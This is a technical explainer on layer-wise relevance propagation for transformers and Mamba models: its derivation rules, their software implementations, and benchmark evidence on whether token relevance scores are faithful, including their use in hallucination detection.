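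Normalization has the opposite problem. RMSNorm, which is common in current language models, divides every number in a vector by the vector's root mean square. For the vector (1, 7), the mean square is 25, so the root mean square is 5 and the result is (0.2, 1.4). If we want to explain the sum of these two numbers, 1.6, gradient×input gives the 1 a score of 0.168 and the 7 a score of −0.168, which add up to zero. The scores cancel because their sum measures how the output responds to rescaling the input, and rescaling, such as doubling the input to (2, 14), leaves the output unchanged.

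The negative score is correct as a sensitivity, because raising the 7 also raises the root mean square enough that the sum of the outputs falls slightly. But it is a poor explanation of the 1.6, since 1.4 of it came from the 7. Treating the divisor 5 as a constant gives scores of 0.2 and 1.4, which add up to 1.6.

Euler's theorem on homogeneous functions covers both cases. If multiplying all the inputs by *t* multiplies the output by $t^k$, then

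$$\sum_i x_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} = k\, f(x)$$

A linear layer without biases has *k* = 1, so gradient×input conserves relevance there. A product of two inputs has *k* = 2, and normalization has *k* = 0.

Real normalization layers add a small constant ε under the square root, so the collapse is not quite complete. For LayerNorm, which also subtracts the mean, Ali and colleagues prove that the fraction of relevance that survives is

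$$1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}[x]}{\varepsilon + \mathrm{Var}[x]}$$

With a variance of 1 and an ε of 10⁻⁶, this is about one millionth. Inside the model, residual connections carry relevance around the normalization steps, which limits the loss. But most language models also normalize the final vector before the unembedding, and no residual connection bypasses that step. The gradient×input scores of the last residual-stream vector therefore sum to almost zero, whatever the logit is.

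Attention combines a product with a softmax. Suppose a head attends to two tokens with values 4 and 8, and their attention scores are 1.10 and 0. The softmax turns these scores into weights of 0.75 and 0.25, so the output is 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 8 = 5. Gradient×input assigns 3 and 2 to the two values, which already accounts for the whole output. But the query and keys also affect the output, through the weights. A larger score for the first token would move weight from the 8 to the 4 and lower the output, so the query gets −0.82 and the keys together get −0.82. The attributions then add up to 3.35 instead of 5.

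If the two values are swapped, the output is 7 but the scores add up to 8.65. Under a simplifying assumption about centered inputs, Ali and colleagues show that the error is twice the attention-weighted covariance between the attention scores and the content that the head averages. Gradient×input can therefore overstate or understate the contribution of a whole attention head.

### Freezing the attention weights

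The remedy in *XAI for Transformers* is to treat the attention weights and the normalization divisor as constants during the backward pass. An attention head then becomes a weighted sum, to which LRP-0 applies:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i\, p_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} x_{i'}\, p_{i'j}}\, R_j$$

Here $p_{ij}$ is the weight that position $j$ gives to position $i$. In the example above, the two values receive 3 and 2, which total 5. In LayerNorm, the only step left to explain is the subtraction of the mean, which is also linear.

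Users can apply these rules without programming the formulas themselves. Deep-learning software lets them detach a quantity, so that the forward pass computes it as usual but the backward pass treats it as a constant. Ali and colleagues detach the attention weights and the normalization divisors, then run ordinary gradient×input. This takes no longer than gradient×input without detaching, and is often faster, because there are fewer derivatives to compute.

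They tested the method with only the attention rule, only the normalization rule, and both. The models classified film reviews, tweets, dialogue, handwritten digits and molecules. On most of these tasks, the method outperformed gradient×input and several attention-based methods in tests that added or removed input features in order of relevance.

The 2022 rule set was incomplete because it kept the ordinary derivative for every other layer, including the activation functions inside the MLPs. Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues were the first to implement LRP for an entire transformer, in 2023, according to Arras and colleagues. Arras and colleagues also point out that freezing the attention weights applies an older rule from work on LSTMs, which gives all the relevance of a product to the "signal" and none to the "gate" that scales it.

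With frozen attention weights, queries receive no relevance, and keys receive none for their part in setting the weights. Suppose a prompt lists where three people live and then asks where Anna lives. Near the end of the prompt, an attention head matches "Anna" in the question to "Anna" in the list and copies "Paris" from that entry. Under the frozen rule, this head passes all its relevance to the vector that supplied "Paris". The "Anna" in the question, which directed the head to the right entry, can receive relevance only by another route, such as through an earlier head that copied its content into a value vector. The scores therefore show where the copied content came from but take the attention pattern as given. This may be enough for some users, but it omits much of how a transformer processes a question.

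### Sending relevance through the softmax

*AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) extended LRP so that queries and keys also receive relevance. This requires one rule for the product of attention weights and values and another for the softmax that produces the weights.

The rule for products divides relevance equally among the factors, and is called the half rule when there are two. Its justification uses Shapley values, a game-theory method that switches the inputs on one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the effect of each. If the factors are 2 and 3 and both start at zero, the first factor switched on leaves the product at zero, and the second raises it to 6. Each factor comes second in half of the orders, so each gets 3.

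An attention head adds up many such products. AttnLRP first divides the relevance of the output among the products in proportion to their size, then halves each share. An attention weight $A_{ji}$ receives

$$R(A_{ji}) = \sum_p A_{ji} V_{ip}\, \frac{R_{jp}}{2\,O_{jp} + \varepsilon}$$

where *j* is the position doing the attending, *i* is the position it attends to, *p* runs over the components of the value vector *V*, and *O* is the head's output. The value $V_{ip}$ gets the same terms, summed over *j* instead of *p*.

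The half rule can give different results for the same function, depending on how a program groups its multiplications. If a network computes 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 as (2 × 3) × 4, halving twice assigns the factors 2, 3 and 4 relevances of 6, 6 and 12. If it computes 2 × (3 × 4), they get 12, 6 and 6. An equal three-way division would give each factor 8. Standard attention avoids this ambiguity because a softmax separates the product of queries and keys from the multiplication by the values. The ambiguity does arise in attention variants that leave out the softmax.

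The softmax rule comes from a first-order Taylor expansion at the actual input. Write $x_i$ for the attention scores and $s_j$ for the weights that the softmax computes from them. Its derivatives are

$$\frac{\partial s_j}{\partial x_i} = s_j(\delta_{ij} - s_i)$$

where $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if *i* and *j* are equal and 0 otherwise. The message from weight *j* down to score *i* is the linear term of the expansion, as a fraction of the weight's value:

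$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = x_i\,\frac{\partial s_j}{\partial x_i}\,\frac{R_j}{s_j} = x_i(\delta_{ij} - s_i)\,R_j$$

The $s_j$ cancels, so the rule never divides by a tiny attention weight. Adding up the messages gives

$$R_i^{\text{in}} = x_i\Big(R_i^{\text{out}} - s_i \sum_j R_j^{\text{out}}\Big)$$

This rule gives exactly what gradient×input gives for a softmax, as Arras and colleagues prove, and it does not conserve relevance among the inputs. Achtibat and colleagues argue that a hidden bias term can absorb the lost relevance, because a softmax over *N* items outputs 1/*N* for each when all the inputs are zero, so part of its output does not depend on the inputs. They also found in preliminary experiments that most earlier rules that forced the softmax to conserve relevance were numerically unstable.

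In the head with values 4 and 8, the hidden bias absorbs more than half of the relevance. The head's output of 5 splits into 2.5 for the values and 2.5 for the weights, with 1.5 going to the first weight and 1 to the second. The first attention score then receives 1.10 × (1.5 − 0.75 × 2.5) = −0.41, which the query and the keys divide equally. The second score is zero, so it receives nothing. Of the 5 units that reached the head, 2.09 continue toward the input and the hidden bias absorbs 2.91. With frozen weights, the values would have received all 5.

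The halving also compounds across layers, so a route through the values of three attention layers carries one eighth of the relevance it would carry with frozen weights. Residual connections still pass on their relevance in full, so AttnLRP shifts credit away from content relayed by several heads in turn and toward content carried by residual connections.

Another limitation of AttnLRP's softmax rule is that it assigns relevance to queries and keys mainly in heads whose attention weights could still shift. If the attention scores in the example were 10 and 0, the first token would take 99.995% of the weight. A small change in the scores would then barely affect the weights, and the rule would pass on less than a thousandth of the relevance it receives. In the prompt about Anna, a head that attended almost entirely to the right entry would therefore assign almost no relevance to the question,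 even though the question determined where the head attended.

Deep Taylor Decomposition, the theory behind these derivations, does not specify which point to expand around. Achtibat and colleagues expand the softmax around the actual input. They expand normalization around zero, because expanding it around the input would let a bias term absorb nearly all the relevance. Each number then keeps its own relevance, as it would if the divisor were treated as a constant. Both choices are reasonable, but Sixt and Landgraf had already criticized the theory in 2022 for leaving the reference point open. The support for AttnLRP comes from experiments, in which its token rankings mostly did better than those of the frozen-attention rules.

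### Activation functions and gates

An activation function such as SiLU or GELU has one input and one output, so the identity rule passes all of the relevance to that input. Gradient×input instead multiplies by the function's slope, which can reverse the sign of the result when the input is negative.

SiLU multiplies its input *z* by the sigmoid of *z*. At *z* = −2, its output is −0.24 and its slope is −0.09. If the derivative of the logit with respect to this output is 1, the output's relevance is −0.24. The identity rule assigns the same relevance to the input, while gradient×input assigns it −2 × −0.09 = +0.18. The slope is negative because SiLU has its minimum at about −1.28 and rises toward zero to the left of it. GELU has a similar minimum. For inputs to the left of the minimum, the two methods give scores of opposite sign, although the neuron's contribution to the next layer is the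 same.

SiLU and GELU both output zero when their input is zero, so there is no relevance to pass on. The problem that the sigmoid causes near zero therefore does not arise here.

A gated MLP also needs a rule for the product of its two factors. If the gate's input is 2, SiLU turns it into 1.76, and multiplying by an ungated factor of 3 gives 5.3. Gradient×input assigns 5.3 to the ungated factor and 6.5 to the gate's input, for a total of 11.8, more than twice the product. The half rule splits the 5.3 equally between the two factors, and the identity rule passes the gate's share through SiLU unchanged, so each input receives about 2.6. Unlike the softmax rule, this combination conserves relevance.

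Freezing the gate would also conserve relevance, by giving all 5.3 to the other factor. But a prompt word that mattered because it opened the gate would get no credit for doing so, which is the same omission that freezing attention makes. The same choice arises in mixture-of-experts models, where a small router network uses a softmax to set how much each of several MLPs contributes. AttnLRP sends relevance into the router, while freezing the router's output would block it.

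### One modified backward pass

Detaching also removes the need to write a separate backward calculation for each of these rules. In the formulas below, square brackets mark a quantity that the backward pass treats as a constant.

| Operation | Rule | Rewritten forward step |
|---|---|---|
| Normalization | Constant divisor | $x\,/\,[\mathrm{rms}(x)]$ |
| Activation function *g* | Identity rule | $z \cdot [g(z)/z]$ |
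| Product | All to the signal *b* | $[a] \cdot b$ |
| Product | Half rule | $\tfrac12 ab + [\tfrac12 ab]$ |
| Softmax | AttnLRP's softmax rule | unchanged |
| Linear layer | LRP-0 | unchanged |

The rewritten steps don't change the model's output. For the product of 2 and 3, the half rule computes 3 + [3], which is still 6. The bracketed 3 is treated as a constant, so the derivative with respect to the 2 is 1.5 rather than 3. Multiplying by the input gives 2 × 1.5 = 3, as the half rule requires.

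Arras and colleagues proved the equivalence for every operation in the table, using the same argument each time. If the relevance of a layer's output equals its activation times the modified derivative, the chain rule gives the layer's input a score of the same form, and this score equals the relevance that the LRP rule assigns. Repeating this step gives the relevance of every token, attention head and neuron from a single backward pass. The positive-only rule also fits this scheme but requires a more elaborate rewriting of each linear layer.

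In this form, LRP no longer divides by $z_j$ in linear layers, so it needs no ε to keep the denominator away from zero. An explicit implementation needs ε, and Arras and colleagues note that its value is somewhat arbitrary and can dampen the scores. For language models, Achtibat and colleagues use a small ε that absorbs a negligible amount of relevance, so the two versions should nearly agree. They use the gamma rule, which boosts positive contributions, only for vision transformers, where they saw much more noise.

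The rewriting also shows that LRP for a transformer is gradient×input with some derivatives changed. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) uses it in this form for models that forecast time series. It ranks the inputs by averaging the absolute relevance of each over many examples, as a stand-in for the average squared derivative. This works only if the inputs have similar scales. A relevance score includes the size of the input as a factor, so an input with large values can rank high even if the forecast is not very sensitive to it.

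Achtibat and colleagues released their rules as a software library, LXT, short for "LRP eXplains Transformers". The original version replaced the backward function of every layer and calculated each relevance explicitly. Arras and colleagues compared it with their own implementation, LRPx, which changes only the nonlinear layers and uses ordinary differentiation for the rest. Across 1,000 sentences, LRPx was faster by a median factor of 1.83 to 1.98 for BERT-base and 1.54 to 1.61 for Llama-3.2-1B, depending on the GPU. The LXT documentation still offers an explicit version but calls it slow. It also states that LRP is a patented technology, free of charge only for personal and scientific use.

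### What it costs to run

LRP's main advantage over methods that delete or alter tokens is that it takes only one forward and one backward pass, whatever the length of the prompt. Deleting tokens one at a time takes a forward pass per token, so a prompt of 2,000 tokens takes 2,000 passes.

Storing all the forward-pass activations that the backward pass needs takes a lot of memory. Checkpointing reduces this by storing activations only at some layers and recomputing the others when the backward pass reaches them. According to Achtibat and colleagues, this requires two forward passes and one backward pass, and memory grows as the square root of the number of layers. In a model with 64 layers, for example, one can store the activations at every eighth layer and recompute eight layers at a time. Deletion requires no stored activations, so it remains an option on hardware that can only just run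 the model.

These figures are for explaining a single number. To explain each token of a 500-token answer separately, LRP needs 500 backward passes.

Optimizing relevance takes still more computation. Allouche and Keshet (2026), in *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time*, do this for models that answer questions about images or sound. At each step of generation, they make small changes to the keys and values so that the image or audio tokens get more of the AttnLRP relevance, with a penalty that keeps the model's next-token probabilities close to their original values. Because relevance is already computed from derivatives, optimizing it requires second derivatives, which are computed over several optimization steps for every generated token.

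LLaVA-1.5-7B's average accuracy on yes-or-no questions about whether an object appears in a picture rose from 79.8% to 87.9%. In the model's picture descriptions, the proportion of sentences that mentioned an object not in the picture fell from 52% to 42.7%, but the proportion of real objects mentioned also fell, from 75.2% to 72%. The gains suggest that relevance is a useful signal for steering a model. They are weaker evidence that the original relevance scores were accurate, because the optimization changes the activations that the scores are meant to explain.

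### State space models

Some language models replace attention with a state space layer, which reads the text in order and keeps a running summary, or state. At step *t*, the layer updates its state *h* and produces an output *y*:

$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t$$

In older designs, *A*, *B* and *C* are fixed after training, so the layer is linear and LRP-0 applies directly. Mamba, the best-known recent design, computes them from the current input, so what the model remembers or forgets depends on that input. Every term is then a product of computed quantities, which gradient×input miscounts, as it does in attention.

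In *MambaLRP* (2024), Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues extended LRP to these models. Like Ali and colleagues, they detach selected quantities and then run gradient×input. Holding *A*, *B* and *C* constant makes the update a weighted sum again. If $A_t$ = 0.5, the old state is 4, $B_t$ = 2 and the new input is 3, the new state is 2 + 6 = 8. A quarter of its relevance goes to the old state and three quarters to the new input.

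The drawback is also the same as with frozen attention. A word that caused the model to keep or discard something from its state receives no relevance for that effect, only for the content it added.

### Relevance for positions

Word order affects a transformer's predictions, but the rules above give no separate score to position. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) calls positional attribution the "missing ingredient" in explaining transformers. It treats each input as a pair of token and position, and propagates relevance to both.

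How LRP handles position depends on how the model represents it. GPT-2 and BERT add a learned position vector to each token's vector at the input. If one component of the token vector is 2, the same component of the position vector is 1, and their sum has a relevance of 6, LRP-0 gives 4 to the token and 2 to the position. When Ali and colleagues checked conservation, they took the combined vector as the input, so any relevance that belonged to the position went to the token. Computing relevance for the token vectors alone leaves out the position's share of the total.

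Most recent models use rotary encodings, which have no position vector at the input. Every attention layer rotates the queries and keys by angles that depend on their positions, so the attention scores depend on the distance between tokens. If the attention weights are frozen, no relevance reaches the rotation. Under AttnLRP, some does, but a rotation by a fixed angle is linear, so all the relevance passes through to the content of the queries and keys. A head that always attends to the previous token is therefore hard to describe using token relevance, because its behavior depends on position and hardly at all on what the tokens are. Giving position its own score requires collecting relevance at the rotations in every layer.

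### Working on the computation graph

LXT and similar libraries attach their rules to named parts of a model, such as an attention block or a normalization layer. Supporting a new architecture means finding those parts in its code and patching them. *Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025) lists the architectures LXT supported at the time: Llama 2 and 3, Gemma 3, Qwen 2 and 3, BERT, GPT-2 and vision transformers.

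DynamicLRP works on the computation graph, the record of elementary operations (such as additions and matrix products) that deep-learning software keeps to calculate derivatives. It has rules for 47 operations. It starts at the output and visits an operation only after all the operations that used its result have sent their relevance back.

The computation graph stores only the values needed to compute derivatives. For an addition, *c* = *a* + *b*, both derivatives are always 1, so the software does not keep *a* and *b*. LRP needs these values to divide the relevance of *c* between them. DynamicLRP postpones the division by using a placeholder called a promise, and continues down both branches until it finds operations whose values are still in memory. It then recomputes *a* and *b* from those values, divides the relevance, and carries the shares down to the places it has already reached.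 With residual connections, two branches can end up waiting for each other, so DynamicLRP has to set some operations aside in a queue.

Lee and Millan Arias ran it on 15 architectures, including Mamba and the speech recognition model Whisper, without writing model-specific code. Its rules covered 99.92% of the 31,465 operations in the graphs, though this figure does not measure how good the rules are.

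The evidence for the system's accuracy comes from tests of its scores. On the image classifier VGG, it scored 1.77 on a measure based on removing the most and least relevant pixels, compared with 1.69 for an established LRP library. In tests where models answered questions about a passage, the highest-scoring token was part of the answer in 93.7% of cases for RoBERTa-large and 95.1% for Flan-T5-large.

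DynamicLRP also shows how a change in software can bring a change in the method. For an addition, the paper divides relevance by absolute size:

$$R_a = \frac{|a|}{|a|+|b|}\,R_c$$

Chefer and colleagues had made the same choice for residual connections. LXT and LRPx use ordinary differentiation for additions, which keeps the signs. The two kinds of software can therefore produce different attributions for the same model and prediction, even if they treat attention identically.

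### The main rule sets compared

The table below compares plain gradient×input with four sets of transformer rules that their users call LRP. RelP, which estimates the effects of editing a model's activations, and the R-lens, which assigns directions inside the model to words, both use rules of these kinds.

| Rule set | Attention | Normalization | Activation functions and gates | Biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
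| Gradient×input | Ordinary derivatives for queries, keys and values | Ordinary derivative, so the total collapses | Ordinary derivative, so a product counts twice | Absorb their share |
| Voita and colleagues, 2020 | Taylor expansion of the softmax around zero, positive-only rule | Taylor expansion around zero | Positive-only rule, no gated MLPs | Scores rescaled to keep the total |
| Ali and colleagues | Constant weights, nothing for queries | Constant divisor | Ordinary derivative | Absorb their share |
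| LRP in the comparison by Arras and colleagues | Constant weights, nothing for queries | Constant divisor | Identity rule, products go entirely to the signal | Absorb their share |
| AttnLRP, from Achtibat and colleagues | Half rule for weights and values, softmax rule for queries and keys | Constant divisor | Identity rule, half rule for products | Absorb their share, as does the softmax's hidden bias |

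## Do the token scores reflect what the model uses? (2024–2026)

LRP with frozen attention weights and AttnLRP often give different scores for the same prediction. Both have reasonable derivations, so choosing between them requires evidence beyond the derivations. Researchers mostly test the scores by removing tokens in order of relevance and recording the effect on the output, or by using prompts where they already know which tokens should matter.

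### Removing tokens in order of relevance

Suppose a model gives a word a logit of 8 after a four-token prompt. Removing the tokens one by one, most relevant first, lowers the logit to 3, 2, 1 and 0. Removing the least relevant first lowers it to 7.5, 7, 5 and 0. With a good ranking, the logit falls early in the first case and late in the second. The usual score is the area between the two curves, which here is 4.5 + 5 + 4 + 0 = 13.5. A random ranking scores about zero on average.

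Using only one of the two orders can change which method scores better. Lee and Millan Arias blurred pixels step by step in pictures given to the image classifier VGG and measured the drop in output over the whole process. When they blurred the most relevant pixels first, the drop was 2.65 for their LRP implementation and 2.87 for SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the picture, so SmoothGrad scored better. A random order gave 2.40, because blurring enough of any picture lowers the output. When they blurred the least relevant pixels first, where a smaller drop is better, the drop was 0.88 for LRP and 1.37 for SmoothGrad. LRP therefore had the larger gap between the two orders.

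The test's main weakness is that it gives the model inputs unlike its training data. When half the words in a review are missing, the output may change because the text is broken rather than because the evidence is gone. Replacing tokens instead of deleting them keeps the length the same but requires choosing a replacement. BERT's training used a mask token throughout, but GPT-2 has no such token. Neither model was trained with all-zero vectors as inputs. LRP-0 also implicitly uses the zero vector as its reference, so a test that sets tokens to zero may favor LRP.

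Redundant evidence causes a different error. If a review calls a film "superb" and later "excellent", removing either word may leave the prediction unchanged even though the model uses both. A high score for the first word removed then counts as a mistake in the test.

Removal tests also check only the order of the scores, so doubling the largest score changes neither curve. Even a perfect result would not show that a token with a relevance of 6 contributed half of a logit of 12.

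### Checking the scores against a known answer

The alternative is to choose a task where we know which part of the input holds the evidence. In reading comprehension, the answer is often a phrase in the passage, and the test checks whether the highest-scoring token lies inside it. In subject-verb agreement, the subject determines whether the verb should be "is" or "are". The inputs are ordinary sentences, which avoids the problem of broken text.

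But these tests assume that the model uses the evidence a person would use. If a sentiment classifier has learned to rate any film by a certain director highly, an accurate attribution would put the relevance on the director's name. A test that counts only words of praise as correct would mark that attribution wrong. Conversely, a grammar parser that always highlights the subject would get full marks on subject-verb agreement without using any information from the model. High marks are evidence about the model only when there is a separate reason to think the model uses the subject.

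### AttnLRP's evaluation in 2024, and two later ones

Achtibat and colleagues tested AttnLRP on three language models, Llama 2, Mixtral 8x7b and Flan-T5, and on vision transformers. They compared it with gradient methods, attention rollout, the method of Chefer and colleagues, frozen-attention LRP, and AtMan, which suppresses tokens inside the attention weights and measures the effect on the output. AttnLRP gave the best results overall. In the answer-location test, the token it scored highest was inside the answer 94% of the time. The overlap between its high-scoring tokens and the answer was 0.84, measured as the number of tokens in both divided by the number in either. All three language models date from 2022 or 2023, so these results are now mainly useful for understanding why later work adopted AttnLRP.

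Lee and Millan Arias ran a similar test with DynamicLRP on SQuAD v2, a standard set of questions about short passages. The top-scoring token lay inside the model's own predicted answer in 97.5% of cases for RoBERTa-large and 98.6% for Flan-T5-large. The rates for the human-marked answer were about four percentage points lower. Agreement with the model's answer is the better measure, because an attribution should explain the answer the model gave, even when that answer is wrong.

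This test is easy to pass, though. A model like RoBERTa finds an answer by scoring every position in the passage as a possible start or end. The residual stream at the chosen position still carries that position's own token, so one would expect that token to receive much of the relevance. Pointing at the position the model picked would do just as well. Lee and Millan Arias did not run any other attribution method on text, and their overlap scores use a different definition from AttnLRP's, so the figures are not evidence that either version is better.

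Their image test on a vision transformer did include other methods. DynamicLRP and AttnLRP both scored 1.46, measured as the area between the two removal curves. Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a reference input, scored 0.10. Gradient×input scored −0.003, about the same as a random order. Because DynamicLRP closely followed AttnLRP's settings, the tie mostly confirms that the software works. The large gap to gradient×input is more informative because it comes from a second research group. However, the DynamicLRP run sent no relevance through the softmax, so its score is not evidence for AttnLRP's rule for queries and keys.

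*Revisiting LRP*, the 2025 paper that gives positions their own relevance, reported better results than earlier methods on vision and language tasks, using models that included LLaMA 3. An improvement is plausible, since attention depends on each token's position as well as its identity. Deleting tokens is an awkward way to test this because each deletion moves every later token up one place. The output can then change because of the move rather than the missing token.

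### Subject-verb agreement in six models

Arras and colleagues ran the most careful known-answer test of LRP on language models. They used about 29,000 Wikipedia sentences in which at least one noun of the opposite number stands between the subject and the verb, as in "the keys to the old cabinet are". The extra noun, called an attractor, makes the task useful for testing attributions because a model that copied the number of the nearest noun would get the verb wrong.

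GPT-2 and Llama were given the sentence up to the verb. BERT, which reads in both directions, was given the whole sentence with the verb masked. Arras and colleagues attributed the difference between the logits of the correct and incorrect verb forms to the input tokens and compared the scores with the subject's position. They kept only the sentences where the model gave the correct form the higher logit, which was between 92% and 97% of them. Always choosing the plural would have been correct for only about two thirds of the verbs.

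One of the methods, ALTI-Logit, had not been compared with LRP before. It splits the logit into contributions from every attention and MLP block, then traces the attention contributions back to the tokens with the attention weights frozen. It does not trace the MLP contributions back, so the token scores account for only part of the logit. The plain gradient method scores each token by the size of its gradient, without multiplying by the input.

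The table shows how often the subject contained one of the two highest-scoring tokens, in percent.

| Model | Frozen-attention LRP | AttnLRP | ALTI-Logit | Gradient | Gradient×input | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 68.8 | 77.5 | – | 77.5 | 29.2 | 8.0 |
| BERT-large | 56.0 | 64.1 | – | 55.5 | 21.2 | 8.0 |
| GPT-2 small | 73.8 | 70.5 | 86.7 | 59.2 | 26.2 | 27.7 |
| GPT-2 XL | 82.3 | 77.9 | 88.5 | 57.9 | 32.1 | 27.7 |
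| Llama-3.2-1B | 69.0 | 88.4 | 69.0 | 28.3 | 36.5 | 24.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 74.7 | 88.5 | 61.4 | 27.5 | 37.7 | 24.1 |

The clearest result is that LRP outperforms gradient×input. Both versions of LRP are gradient×input with some derivatives changed, and on Llama-3.2-1B those changes raise the score from 36.5% to as much as 88.4%. On GPT-2 small, unmodified gradient×input does slightly worse than random scores. These results are good evidence that the transformer rules improve the attributions.

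The best-scoring method on the benchmark varies by model, so the benchmark does not settle which rules to use. AttnLRP clearly wins on Llama. On GPT-2 it comes third, behind ALTI-Logit and frozen-attention LRP, so sending relevance into the queries and keys seems to have made the token scores worse there. On BERT-base, the plain gradient does as well as AttnLRP. Arras and colleagues could not explain why the results differ so much between model families that share most of their components. Without an explanation, a good result on one family is only weak evidence that the same rules will work on another.

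Which method does better also depends on the measure. On GPT-2 small, ALTI-Logit ranks the subject highest more often than LRP does, but LRP gives the subject a larger fraction of the positive relevance, 36.7% against 34.2%. No method gives the subject more than 41% on any of the six models. Taken literally, this means that most of the support for the correct verb form came from other words. That could be true, since a word like "many" also calls for a plural verb, or it could be noise. The benchmark counts only the subject as correct, so its results can't distinguish between these explanations.

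A fourth measure required a positive score for the subject and a zero or negative score for everything else. The LRP methods and ALTI-Logit did worse than random on it, while gradient×input, otherwise one of the weakest methods in the table, did best. Arras and colleagues concluded that the measure rests on a false assumption about signs. They are probably right, but without a valid measure, the signs of the scores remain untested.

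A benchmark's labels can also be wrong. An earlier benchmark for ALTI-Logit marked the first subject in each sentence as correct, even when it belonged to a different verb. Fixing this raised ALTI-Logit's mean reciprocal rank (the average of one divided by the subject's rank) on GPT-2 small from about 0.60 to 0.81. Arras and colleagues identified subjects with an automatic parser, whose mistakes add some noise to every method's score.

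In all these results, the target being explained is the difference between two verb forms. Changing the target can reverse the sign of a score and might also change the ranking of the methods. The ranking in the table is untested for single logits, which are the target in many applications, and for the model's mistakes, which are often what a user most wants to explain.

### Conservation and faithfulness

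Conservation alone does not show that the scores reflect what the model uses, though LRP papers often present it as a reason to trust them. Splitting the logit evenly over all the tokens also conserves it, and would give the same scores for any other model that gave the same logit.

A less extreme example is to take accurate scores for "the keys to the old cabinet" and swap those of "keys" and "cabinet". The sum is unchanged, but the wrong noun now has the higher score. For a 30-token prompt, conservation fixes only the total, so 29 of the scores can still take any value. Requiring conservation at every layer doesn't solve the problem, because a method could still spread the relevance evenly at each layer.

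Achtibat and colleagues accept this point. They treat decompositions that conserve relevance as candidates, and add that a faithful one should also approximate the original function as closely as possible. Their AttnLRP rules prioritize this approximation over conservation by letting a hidden bias absorb relevance at every softmax.

The agreement benchmark also shows no clear link between conservation and accuracy. Frozen-attention LRP conserves relevance, apart from biases, and AttnLRP does not. AttnLRP did better than frozen-attention LRP on BERT and Llama but worse on GPT-2. The plain gradient, which does not divide up the logit, tied for first on BERT-base.

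Conservation still has practical uses. It puts relevance in the same units as the logit, and it helps to catch programming errors.

### Do the impossibility theorems cover LRP?

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved a more general negative result in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. For any complete and linear attribution method and a moderately flexible class of models, the scores answer some questions about a model's behavior no better than random guessing. One such question is whether the output would rise or fall if a feature changed. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the output and its value at a reference input, or its average over several such inputs. It is linear if its scores for the sum of two models are the sums of their separate scores.

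The theorems cover Integrated Gradients and SHAP, a method based on Shapley values. Whether they cover LRP depends on the rules and the network. LRP-0 is linear, because running two networks side by side and adding their outputs also adds their relevances, but the positive-only rule is not linear. LRP-0 satisfies completeness on a ReLU network without biases, where an all-zero input gives an output of zero and the relevances add up to the whole output. But doubling the input to such a network always doubles the output, so the network may lack some of the flexibility that the theorems need.

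With biases, completeness generally fails. Take a network with one input, *x* = 1, and one hidden neuron:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$$

The output is 1, and LRP-0 gives *x* a relevance of 1. Now add a second neuron that is switched off at *x* = 1:

$$g(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + 5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(0.5 - x)$$

The output is still 1, and so is the relevance of *x*. But *g* is 2.5 at *x* = 0. With zero as the reference, a complete method would give *x* a score of 1 − 2.5 = −1.5, so LRP-0 is not complete here. The relevance AttnLRP loses at each softmax is another reason it is not complete. LRP scores can also depend on how a program arranges the calculation, whereas the theorems concern methods that depend only on the function computed.

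So the theorems as stated do not apply to LRP on language models, but the example shows the same failure directly. Setting *x* to zero lowers *f* from 1 to 0 and raises *g* from 1 to 2.5, yet LRP gives *x* the same score for *f* and *g*. The score does not account for the neuron that is off at the actual input, and deleting a word from a prompt is often a large enough change to switch such neurons on.

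Bilodeau and colleagues recommend first deciding what one wants to know, then running the model on the relevant inputs. To check whether an answer depends on a certain sentence, one can delete the sentence and generate the answer again. This takes one extra run and directly measures the effect of that edit. LRP is more useful when there are too many possible edits to try them all, because it can help decide which to try first.

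### Detecting answers that ignore the documents

Some researchers study whether relevance is useful, without testing whether it is faithful. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search system finds a document and the language model answers a question from it, but sometimes the document does not support the answer. In *LRP4RAG*, Hu, He and colleagues (2024) proposed detecting these hallucinations from the relevance of the document's tokens to the answer.

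The researchers first compared answers that human annotators had labeled as normal or hallucinated, 989 from each of two Llama models. The median total relevance of the prompt was higher for normal answers. They took this to mean that models rely less on the document and more on what they learned in training when they hallucinate. But part of the difference may simply reflect how strongly the model favored its tokens, wherever the evidence came from, because the relevance starts from the model's highest logit and a higher logit means more relevance to distribute.

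A simple threshold on average relevance did little to detect hallucinations. For Llama-13B, the best reported threshold was 59.4% accurate, while labelling every answer "normal" would have scored 59.7% (590 of 989 answers). Classifiers trained on the full pattern of relevance did better, reaching 69.9% for Llama-13B and 69.2% for Llama-7B. For Llama-7B, always giving the more common label scores 51.6%. Relevance therefore contains some information about hallucination in these data.

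On a second dataset, Dolly-15k, the same kind of classifier hardly worked. For answers from Qwen2.5-3B, the four classifiers scored between 58.5% and 64.2%, while always guessing "normal" would have scored about 63%.

The best version of LRP4RAG uses a language model as the judge. It keeps the 20% of the document's sentences with the highest relevance and also asks the model to pick the sentences that matter most. The judge then compares the two selections with each other and each selection with the answer. In one example, the question was what a bird called the Mauritius fody looks like, and the model replied that the species is endangered. The relevance-based selection emphasized the bird's endangered status, while the other described its plumage. The judge detected the mismatch and correctly flagged the answer.

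This version was right 77.2% of the time on the Qwen2.5-3B answers, compared with 73.1% for the best rival, which reads hallucination from the model's hidden states. It is hard to tell how much of this came from LRP. Hu and colleagues removed the three comparisons one at a time:

| Comparison removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 77.2% |
| Relevance-based selection with the model's selection | 73.8% |
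| Relevance-based selection with the answer | 71.5% |
| Model's selection with the answer | 70.2% |

Removing the only comparison that does not use LRP caused the largest loss. The other two losses suggest that relevance-based selection helps, but the judge might benefit from any second, shorter version of the document. The result supports checking answers against short extracts, but it gives little support for using LRP to choose them, because the experiment has no run without LRP and none that chooses sentences at random or by their gradients.

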